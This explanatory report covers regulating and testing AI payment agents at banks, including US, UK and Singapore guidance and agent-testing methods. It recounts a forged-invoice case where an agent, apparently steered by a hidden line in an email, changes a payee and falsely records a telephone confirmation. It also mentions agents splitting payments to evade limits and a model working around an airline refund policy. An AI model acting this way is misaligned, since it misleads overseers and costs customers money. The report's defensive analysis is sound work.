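| 10:04:05 | Payment system | Agent 12 prepares an order for £48,000 | The agent chose the payee and amount |
| 10:07:50 | Payment system | Employee 88 releases the order; the screen showed only the name and amount | The employee approved the payment without seeing the change |
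| 10:07:53 | Settlement system | Payment complete | The bank could no longer recall it |
| 10:08:30 | Case file | Agent 12 writes that the client confirmed by telephone | This is a claim that needs checking |
| All morning | Telephone system | No calls between the bank and the firm | The agent's note is false |

With these records, the bank can attribute the payee change to its agent and the release to its employee, but it cannot tell who wrote the email. The firm's email provider may have login records that reveal an intruder, so the bank should ask the firm to preserve them promptly.

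The records also don't show why the agent answered "yes". The hidden line is an obvious possible cause, and repeated runs with and without it could provide more evidence. But the bank can find the faulty control without knowing the cause. Its policy check relied on the agent's answer about whether a call had taken place, when it could have used data from the telephone system.

The firm should receive a readable copy of the entries that concern it, with other customers' data removed. The most important are the database entry that names agent 12 and the telephone record that shows no call. Without them, the firm would have only its own word to dispute the case file, much as the subpostmasters had only theirs to dispute Horizon's records.

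## US model risk guidance and the question whether an agent is a model

If a bank's AI agent sends £48,000 to a fraudster, a supervisor will want to know who tested the agent before it was deployed. In 2011, US regulators advised banks to have independent reviewers check each model, such as those that produce credit scores. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance and left AI agents out of the new version. People now disagree about whether an agent is a model and whether the regulators should have left agents out.

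### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 4 April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. Under the guidance, a model was any quantitative way of turning input data into "quantitative estimates" with the help of theories from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative.

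A model in this sense has three components. In a credit-scoring model, the first takes in the applicant's income and payment history, the second calculates the chance of default, and the third turns the result into a score a loan officer can use.

The agencies saw model risk as arising mainly when a model contains errors or when a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose, for instance by applying a score built for mortgage borrowers to small firms. They wanted developers to begin by stating the model's purpose clearly, document the theory behind it and test it with extreme inputs. Developers also had to check how the model affected any other model that used its results. Independent validators then reviewed the work, and the bank kept monitoring the model because markets and customers change.

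The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a launch date lacks the right incentive, and one whom managers can ignore lacks influence. The agencies also warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that benefit them. This warning applies well to agents, because a payments team whose agent has cut a five-minute job to 30 seconds has little reason to look for its mistakes.

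In a footnote, the agencies said that methods too qualitative to meet the definition should also go through "a rigorous control process", but they did not describe one.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the earlier method. Validators still examine a model's design and compare its output with real outcomes, and effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and standing. But the agencies now describe "sound practice" instead of writing that banks "should ensure" something.

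The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which must now be "complex". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that methods that apply only "mathematical" theories no longer count. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory.

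The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance. The agencies had already adopted this position for all their guidance in 2021. They can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a validation, but could do so if the omission amounted to an unsafe practice.

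In a footnote, the agencies wrote that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the guidance's scope. Generative AI here means models that produce text, images or code. In the same footnote, the agencies told banks to use their general risk management and governance to decide what controls these tools need. The guidance's principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud.

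In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites banks and the public to submit evidence, often before regulators decide whether to write new guidance. More than seven months after the bulletin, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request.

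### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC has since published a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing agents, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026). A September executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's term for AI, so the framework applies to a chatbot that answers questions about card fees as well as to far more capable systems.

The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it to decide what to ask, and should adapt their questions to the bank's size and to how much is at stake. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

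The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two appear twice because the OCC counts human approval and monitoring as both control and oversight, and cybersecurity as both control and resilience.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the agent to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
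| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval and monitoring; model risk; management of data; customers' privacy; compliance with the law; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human approval and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
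| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Under the first component, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what an agent is and is not for, who or what can start it, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Performance monitoring may cover average results and also rare events that could do serious harm. This matters for payments, where an agent can perform very well on average and still misdirect one very large sum. Under the cybersecurity component, the breadth of an agent's permissions counts as part of what an attacker can exploit.

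The model risk component is the most surprising because, less than seven months after helping exclude agents from the model risk guidance, the OCC told examiners that some of the same principles may be useful for agents. Banks may have to adapt those principles because agents behave differently from run to run, change quickly and often depend on models that a supplier keeps updating.

### Classifying agents by what they can do

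The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much authority to decide and act the bank has handed over. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with the right to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

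Morrison Foerster lists further factors that a bank may weigh, including whether an action is reversible, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how wide the permissions are. The building firm's request shows why they matter. Each of the three agents below could run on the same language model:

| What the agent may do | Likely harm from a forged invoice | Can the bank undo it? | Authority transferred |
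|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the email for a clerk | The clerk reads a misleading summary | Yes | Very little |
| Propose a new account number, which a clerk must confirm | The clerk wastes a telephone call, or confirms a false number | Yes, until a payment goes out | Some |
| Change the account number and release the payment | The fraudster receives £48,000 | Usually not | Nearly all |

A bank that classified AI by sophistication would put all three in the same tier. If it classified them by consequence and transferred authority, the first would need little more than a label with an instruction for the clerk to check the original. The third would need the controls the OCC suggests for high-consequence uses, including tighter restrictions, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger arrangements for failures.

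This is the best idea in the framework, and it is consistent with the simulated bank's results on permissions. The framework's weakness is that it phrases nearly every suggestion as something a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner who finds that the third agent has had no independent testing will know that the omission matters, but not how much testing would have been enough.

The framework also has limited reach. The OCC supervises national banks, but BNY's main bank has a New York charter and the Federal Reserve as its federal supervisor. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September. A large banking group with both national and state charters could therefore face two sets of questions about the same agent.

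### Three definitions and one invoice

The UK regulator's definition of a model is wider. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, published *SS1/23* (2023) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The definition closely follows the American one from 2011, with one important change. As quoted in Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, it accepts output that is "quantitative or qualitative". The three definitions give different answers for the agent that handles the £48,000 invoice:

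| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Complex, and statistical, economic or financial | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical |
| Output | A quantitative estimate | A quantitative estimate | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Is the invoice agent a model? | Probably not | No | Probably yes |

Under the 2011 text, the email and invoice are acceptable inputs, and a language model uses statistics. The difficulty is the agent's output, which consists of a request to change an account number and another to pay £48,000. The second request contains a number, but the agent copied it from the invoice rather than estimating it.

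The payments team uses the agent's finished request, not the probabilities from which the language model picks each token, such as "York". One could still argue that the agent is a model because those probabilities are quantitative estimates and the software that picks a token is the third component, which turns estimates into useful information. That argument fits the wording of the 2011 definition better than its purpose. If the bank asked the same agent for the chance that the email was forged, and it answered 7%, that answer would be a quantitative estimate and the definition would fit much better.

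The 2026 text raises the same difficulty, but the footnote makes it irrelevant by excluding agents regardless of what they produce. The exclusion oddly divides the controls on a single payment. Suppose an agent consults a conventional fraud-scoring model, and fixed rules then decide whether the payment may go ahead. The guidance covers the fraud score, but not the agent that decides what to do about it or the fixed rules meant to restrain the agent.

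SS1/23 covers the agent more naturally. The agent's decision to treat a "close match" between names as good enough is a qualitative output, and so is its proposal to change the supplier's account number. For a payment, the model produces a tool call, which is an output in the ordinary sense, and the payment system carries it out. This answers a possible objection that a payment is an action and not an output.

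The wider definition leaves the question open for some UK banks. The PRA addressed SS1/23 to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Smaller banks generally don't have this permission, so the policy might not cover the building firm's bank. Forvis Mazars adds that firms must write their own definition of a model, which gives a bank some room to decide how it treats agents.

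### Which part is the model?

A bank that wants to validate its agent has to decide what to validate. Testing the language model alone would not show what the bank had built with it, because the same model could summarise emails for one team and release payments for another. The language model is still the obvious candidate, because it is already called a model and its supplier gives it a version number.

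Defining the model as the language model plus its standing instructions is closer to adequate. If a manager deletes the instruction "telephone the customer before changing an account number", the agent becomes far more dangerous even though the language model hasn't changed. The agent's tools also affect its risk. For example, an agent can't misread a "close match" result if its name-checking tool returns only "yes" or "no".

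Permissions are a less obvious part, since they do not affect what the language model writes. Suppose two agents read the forged invoice and generate the same request to change the supplier's account number. Only one has permission to change payees, so the customer database accepts its request and rejects the other. A validator who compared only the agents' text would rate them the same, even though one of them helped the fraudster.

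The sensible unit to assess is therefore the whole combination of language model, instructions, tools and permissions for one stated use. This has a basis in the 2011 guidance, in which the Federal Reserve and OCC noted that models usually sit inside larger information systems and asked for controls and testing to make sure the two work together. This was a secondary concern for credit scores, because the surrounding system mostly delivered data and displayed the result. It matters more for an agent, because the surrounding system determines what actions follow from the model's output.

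Treating each combination of language model, instructions, tools and permissions as a separate model creates a lot of work. A bank with one language model, five sets of instructions, four sets of tools and three levels of permission could build 60 agents. If its inventory listed only the language model, none of them would appear in it. The bank would probably build far fewer than 60, but it would also keep changing them. If the supplier updates the language model monthly and the bank edits an agent's instructions weekly, that agent changes 64 times a year, and a six-week validation would be out of date before it was finished.

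A bank could test every change automatically and save full validation for material ones. Deleting the short sentence about telephoning the customer would be material, as would adding a right to release payments, but correcting a spelling mistake would not. Morrison Foerster's account of the OCC framework suggests a similar approach, in which banks assess each use before launch and again after material changes. Singapore's regulator has gone into more detail on how banks should list and test their agents.

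### Validate it like a model or manage it like a clerk?

People who want agents validated can draw on SS1/23's wording, though the PRA wrote the definition before banks had deployed many agents. Their best argument is that reading an agent's instructions or code doesn't show how often it will make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, so someone has to measure this. That should be someone other than the team that built the agent, which wants to launch it, or the team that uses it, which benefits from the time saved. Regulators reached much the same conclusion about quantitative models in 2011.

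Roval AI, a technology supplier, argues the opposite in *SR 26-2 lands*. It says model risk guidance assumes that a model produces an estimate, whereas an agent produces an action. Validators check whether an estimate is accurate, but for an action the bank needs to know whether someone authorised it, whether it can be reversed and whether it has limits. Roval AI still thinks that monitoring, clear roles and independent audit apply to agents.

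On this view, agents belong with operational risk, alongside staff and processes. US regulators have in effect put them there. The April footnote leaves agents to a bank's general risk management, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI changes existing risks such as operational, compliance and credit risk. BNY takes the comparison with staff further with its "digital employees".

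Roval AI is right that comparing estimates with outcomes is not enough, but accuracy still matters for actions. An agent can act within its authority and limits, and pay the wrong timber supplier because two names look alike. Permissions and validation answer different questions about that risk. Take the earlier example of an agent whose limits cap the loss between four-hourly checks at £240,000. If its 24 payments in that time average £5,000 and validation shows that 1% go to the wrong account, the bank should expect to misdirect about £1,200:

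24 payments × £5,000 × 0.01 = £1,200

With an error rate of 10%, the figure would be £12,000, and the cap would still be £240,000. A bank needs the error rate to tell a good agent from a bad one, and the cap to know what a successful attack would cost.

The comparison with staff also fails when a supplier updates the language model. A clerk who was careful on Friday will normally be careful on Monday, but an agent updated over the weekend may handle close matches differently, even though its name, login and manager are the same. Its good record is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave than a clerk's would be. Managers are used to judging people by their record and may not notice the difference.

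Agents therefore need both validation and the controls on staff and processes, whether or not they are models. But the label often determines which department gets involved. In many banks, most of the people who know how to test a statistical system work on the model risk team, which can block a launch. If a business unit registers its agent as a "process", that team may never see it.

### Is the gap useful or dangerous?

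According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting on 1 May that the revised guidance covers traditional models and basic AI applications, while she expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative AI and agents. She also called for a review of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI was "fit for the future". The American Bankers Association welcomed the revision because it left room for responsible innovation.

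The argument for leaving this gap in the guidance is that detailed rules would become outdated. Guidance written in 2024 might have told banks how to stop the attacks that worked on GPT-4o, most of which fail against the best current models. It might also have led banks to stop work on useful agents because the banks could not produce documents designed for credit-scoring models.

Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the exclusion does not excuse banks from dealing with the risks, even though regulators have signalled that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

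Events give Harker some support. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Agents are still subject to supervision even though the guidance does not cover them.

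The sharpest criticism came in an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It concedes that the old framework suited language models poorly and was slowing their use, but argues that the OCC, though right to remove it, should have replaced it. The article raises particular concern about groups of agents in which each works from the previous one's output. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and a validator. When four agents handle an invoice in turn, a mistake by the first may surface only in the work of the fourth, and the sequence as a whole may have no owner.

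That concern is sound, but some of the article's evidence is weak. It cites a finding that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, without describing the system or the test. It also warns that insurers may now exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for a misdirected £48,000 anyway.

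Some politicians want regulators to do more. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because she worried that those policies would obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

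Her concern points to the main practical problem with the gap, which is that an examiner who finds an untested payments agent can ask about it but has no published standard to judge it by. To go further, the examiner has to show that the lack of testing is an unsafe practice, which is much easier after a loss like the building firm's.

The exclusion is also very broad, because the April footnote puts a tool that summarises meetings in the same excluded group as an agent that releases payments. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics describes a similar mistake, in which regulators and investors treated all AAA-rated debt as about equally safe, whether it came from a solid company or a complicated bundle of mortgages. The OCC's November framework separates the two kinds of system, but only as a suggestion to its own examiners.

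The rapid pace of change in the technology justifies leaving detailed test methods out of the guidance, but not leaving out the basics. A bank can list its agents, name an owner for each and have each one independently tested before launch, whichever language model it uses. The 2011 guidance kept to basics of this kind, which is largely why it lasted 15 years while many banks moved from simple formulas to machine learning.

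It is less certain that including agents would have changed what banks do. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about outside AI systems, even though the UK has the wider definition of a model. SS1/23 does not apply to all of those firms, so the evidence is imperfect, but it suggests that a definition achieves little unless supervisors check what firms do to comply with it. To find out how US banks compare, the agencies could use their promised request for information to ask how many of the banks' agents were independently tested before launch and how many failed.

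## Singapore's AI guidelines and the testing of multi-step agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, included AI agents in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, whereas US regulators left them out of their model risk guidance. MAS expects banks to list their uses of AI, judge how much harm each could do, and test and monitor them accordingly. Banks still have to work out much of the testing method themselves, and testing an agent that takes 20 steps differs from testing a credit score.

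### What MAS expects

MAS published a draft of the guidelines on 13 November 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The final version applies to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that institutions may implement the guidelines in two stages. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and on the skills and resources a firm needs, apply by 7 October 2028.

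The first stage covers the inventory and risk ratings, and the second covers testing. A bank could therefore list a payments agent in October 2027, rate it as high risk, and leave it untested for another year, until MAS expects the matching controls to be in place.

Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, so a bank that ignores them commits no offence, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses the bank. The guidelines also give Singaporean examiners a published standard to cite, which US examiners lack.

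The draft asked for a firm-wide inventory, as MLex (2025) summarised it, and for an assessment of "risk materiality", how much a particular use of AI matters if it goes wrong. Firms were to consider impact, complexity and reliance. For the agent that handles the £48,000 invoice, impact is the money and the harm to the building firm. Complexity covers how many systems are involved and how hard the agent's behaviour is to explain. Reliance is how far the bank depends on the agent without human checks, which resembles the OCC's "transfer of agency". An agent that summarises the invoice and one that pays it might score the same on complexity but would differ greatly on impact and reliance.

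The rating then determines how strictly the bank applies the life-cycle controls, which run from design to retirement. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) reports that the draft's controls include data management, transparency, fairness, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and arrangements with outside suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final text holds institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when a third party developed or runs it. This would make it hard for a bank to rely mainly on its supplier's assurances, as most firms in the 2026 UK survey did.

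MAS has given less detail on agents in particular, and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. It has published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework developed with banks and technology firms. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or approving credit applications. A checkpoint verifies and records each proposed action before it happens, to keep the agent within its mandate and risk limits. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tried SAFR in areas including payments and treasury operations.

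SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of supervisory expectations (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and MAS has not committed to making it mandatory. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents SAFR as a shift from overseeing models in advance to controlling agents as they run. Banks need both, because a checkpoint that enforces limits cannot show how often an agent picks the wrong payee.

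### One entry for each agent

In Project MindForge, MAS and 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced a toolkit for applying the guidelines. It came out on 20 March 2026, nearly seven months before the final guidelines, so banks need to check its advice against the final text. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* reports that the participants included the Singaporean banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, and that the toolkit consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and a supplement of case studies from participating institutions. Like the BNY case study that Microsoft published, these case studies come from firms that chose what to disclose, so they are better evidence of how a bank can organise the work than of how well the controls perform.

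The operational handbook includes a template for an "AI card", a standard record of an AI system. A bank that runs many agents on one language model could keep two linked sets of records. The first would have one entry for the language model, with its supplier, version and known weaknesses. The second would have one entry for each agent. If researchers discovered a new way to attack the model, the bank could then find every affected agent within minutes. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

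| Item | Entry for invoice agent 12 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Handle business customers' emailed payment requests; no other use permitted |
| Owner | Head of business payments |
| Language model | Exact version, with a link to the model's own entry |
| Instructions | Version 31, with the date and author of the last change |
| Tools | Read email, read customer records, check payee names, propose a payee change |
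| Permissions | Read one customer's records per case; cannot change payees or release payments |
| Outside material | Emails and invoices from anyone |
| Connected systems | Passes confirmed cases to the payments agent |
| Risk rating | High impact, high complexity, moderate reliance |
| Evidence | Date of the last independent test, its results and unresolved faults |
| Current authority | Proposes changes; a clerk makes them |

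The "outside material" line matters because an agent that reads strangers' invoices is much easier to attack than one with the same tools that reads only the bank's own records. It is easy to leave out because it describes neither the model nor its permissions. The line on connected systems also matters, because an agent with few permissions can still cause a large loss if another agent acts on what it passes along.

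The entry also gives the bank something to compare a proposed change against when it decides how much new testing to do:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with no effect on decisions | Correct a spelling mistake | Run the automatic tests |
| Instructions that govern a decision | Accept a "close match" if only the first name differs | Independent review and a full set of tests |
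| A new tool for reading | Let the agent open links in emails | Full tests, including hidden instructions |
| A new tool for acting, or wider permissions | Let the agent change payees | New risk rating and full validation |
| Narrower permissions | Cut the limit from £10,000 to £5,000 | Test what the agent does at the new limit |
| A new version of the language model | The supplier retires the old one | Full tests and a temporary cut in authority |
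| A change in a connected system | The name check starts returning a new answer | Test every agent that uses it |

If a bank lowers an agent's payment limit, the agent might split payments to finish its task. Many banks would not test this change, because a reduction in permissions looks harmless. Changes in other systems are also easy to miss. For example, the team that runs the name check may not know that an agent depends on it.

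Suppliers can also alter a product without telling the bank. Fintech News Singapore gives the example of a patch that a vendor installs automatically under a contract that does not mention such updates. It describes this as one of the main problems MindForge addressed. A bank should ask for a fixed version and advance notice, but it can also watch for unannounced changes by running the same 200 test cases every night. An agent that normally passes 98% would get about 196 right. A drop to 180 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a drop to 194 easily could, so the nightly run would catch only large changes.

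### Judging the whole run

Validators can test a credit-scoring model on past borrowers, but past cases alone aren't enough to test an agent, because one run may contain dozens of tool calls that each depend on earlier results. If the agent requests a record that the clerk who handled the original case never opened, the case file won't contain it. The bank therefore has to build a working copy of its systems, with invented customers, in which the agent can act freely.

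A test then checks three things: the final state of the systems (such as which account numbers changed and which orders are in the queue), what the agent told the customer or the clerk, and the steps the agent took. The steps matter because some are failures even if everything turns out well. Four runs of the building firm's request, this time with a genuine email, show why a bank needs all three checks. In these runs, the agent may change the payee itself once someone has telephoned the firm.

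| Run | Final state | Message to the firm | Route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payee changed, order queued | Correct | Arranged the call first | Pass |
| B | Payee changed, order queued | Correct | Changed the payee before the call | Fail |
| C | Payee changed, no order queued | "Your payment has been sent" | Arranged the call first | Fail |
| D | Payee changed, order queued | Correct | Opened another customer's records | Fail |

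A test that checked only the final state would pass runs B and D. Run B is the most worrying failure because the same behaviour would have sent £48,000 to a fraudster if the email had been forged.

The validator should list the forbidden steps and the few compulsory ones, and leave the agent free to choose the rest. A test that required one exact sequence would fail an agent for checking the balance before the payee, and the bank would learn nothing about safety from that failure.

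*From Tasks to Teams*, a research paper on groups of agents, applied this approach to managing finances, online shopping and transactional services, using six language models. Its method flagged most of the unsafe runs and only a few of the safe ones. It also found three hazards that ordinary benchmark scores do not show. The first is stale information. For example, an agent might check a balance, wait ten minutes for an approval, then pay from an account that is now empty. The second is a "race condition", in which two agents act on the same record at once and the result depends on which finishes first. The third is fragility when connected systems are slow or overloaded. A bank's test copy of its systems will usually be fast and lightly used, so validators have to add delays, error messages and competing agents.

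### Errors add up, and results vary

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step sounds dependable. If a task takes 20 steps and every one has to be right, the chance of a clean run is much lower:

chance of a clean run = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 runs in 100 would contain an error, compared with about 9 in 100 for the nine-step version of the invoice request. To complete 99% of 20-step runs without an error, the agent would need to be right about 99.95% of the time at each step, which is about one error in every 2,000 steps.

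The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice, agents often notice that a tool call has failed and try again. If the agent in the example corrected half of its errors, the chance of a clean result would rise from 82% to 90%. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult cases, so more runs are clean than the formula predicts. The formula is most useful as a warning against judging an agent by its accuracy on single steps. It also shows the value of shorter tasks and checks halfway through.

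An average success rate does not show how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. The usual measure of consistency is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at one task. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but not a bank whose agent makes payments, because the bank cannot discard a payment once it is sent. Suppliers sometimes report pass@k, so a bank should check which measure it has been given.

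To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c:

pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all n)

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, there are 36 ways to choose two successful runs and 45 ways to choose any two, so pass^2 is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. Testers then average the result over all tasks.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose the first has a 90% chance of success on every kind of request. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on nine kinds of request out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The bank should prefer the second agent because it can send the tenth kind of request to a clerk, whereas it can't predict which requests the first agent will get wrong.

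Detecting rare errors takes many test runs. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A bank that wants to show that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Running the same invoice 3,000 times would show only that the agent can handle that invoice.

### The customer-service benchmarks

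The best-known public test of this kind is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. The agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline, with a written policy to follow and tools that can change a database. A second language model plays the customer and reveals the customer's request over the course of a conversation. A program then compares the database with the correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

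*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks set at a telecoms company, where the customer also has to act, for instance by changing a setting on a phone, and the agent has to guide them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had scored 98.7% on the telecoms tasks, so they can no longer separate the best models.

Banking turned out to be harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial firm whose rules and products are described in about 700 linked documents. The agent must find the relevant ones before it changes an account. The best model scored about 25.5% when the test appeared in March, and results got much worse over repeated attempts. Developers have since released several stronger models, so that score may understate what agents can do now. Agents had trouble finding the right document and applying complicated internal policies. These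 problems are likely to last longer than the score, because real banks have many more than 700 documents, some of which contradict each other.

Benchmarks can also score runs wrongly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so an unchanged database counts as success. Much of a bank's test set will be requests the agent should refuse, including requests to pay forged invoices. The validators should therefore check that the agent refused for the right reason and told the right person, and report the agent's results on legitimate requests separately.

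Anthropic described the opposite mistake when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In one airline task, the policy did not allow changes to the cheapest tickets, and the agent was supposed to refuse. The model noticed that the policy allowed upgrades, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. This was scored as a failure, although each step was within the rules. An airline might welcome such a workaround, but a bank would be less happy if an agent found a similar way around a payment limit. Banks therefore have to state in their policies what each limit is for, and their testers have to decide in advance which workarounds count as breaches.

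Benchmark scores are useful for ruling models out. If a model is inconsistent when it serves a simulated shop, a bank has little reason to expect better from it with payments. A high score is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform at a bank. The simulated customers mostly want honest help, while some of a bank's customers will be fraudsters, and the agents tested against simulated fraudsters in *FraudBench* did much worse. The tests are also small. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Developers can also train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. Finally, each score applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools, which will not be the bank's.

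Each bank therefore needs its own private tests, but no bank sees every kind of fraud. The Future of Finance Institute, which MAS set up to develop good practices for deploying agents, began work in November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). It would be a good place to keep a shared set of banking tasks that suppliers cannot see.

### Giving an agent more authority

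Even a good private test cannot include everything that customers will send, so a bank should let an agent start with little authority and add more as evidence accumulates. The thresholds below are illustrations:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Work on copies of real requests, with no effect | 3,000 varied runs with no forbidden step |
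| Proposal | Propose changes and payments that clerks carry out | Clerks correct fewer than one in 200, and catch most of the errors planted to test them |
| Limited action | Make small payments that the bank can recall | Three months in which daily checks find no unexplained change |
| Wider action | Make larger payments, with a person on the loop | None; sampling and monitoring continue |

In the shadow stage, clerks handle requests as usual and the bank compares their decisions with the agent's. When the two differ, somebody has to check which decision was right, because the clerk will sometimes be wrong.

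Testing an agent against rare dangers takes a long time with ordinary traffic alone. If the bank receives 2,000 requests a day and one in 500 contains a forged change of account, the agent would see four forgeries a day. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, the bank would need about 300 forgeries without a miss, which would take 75 days. The bank would also have to know which requests were forged. Adding realistic forgeries to the shadow stage would shorten the test.

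Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports that Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager gets. The comparison supports starting with tight limits, but it helps less in deciding when to relax them, because an agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave once the supplier replaces the model. After a replacement, the agent should go back at least one stage until it has passed the full tests again.

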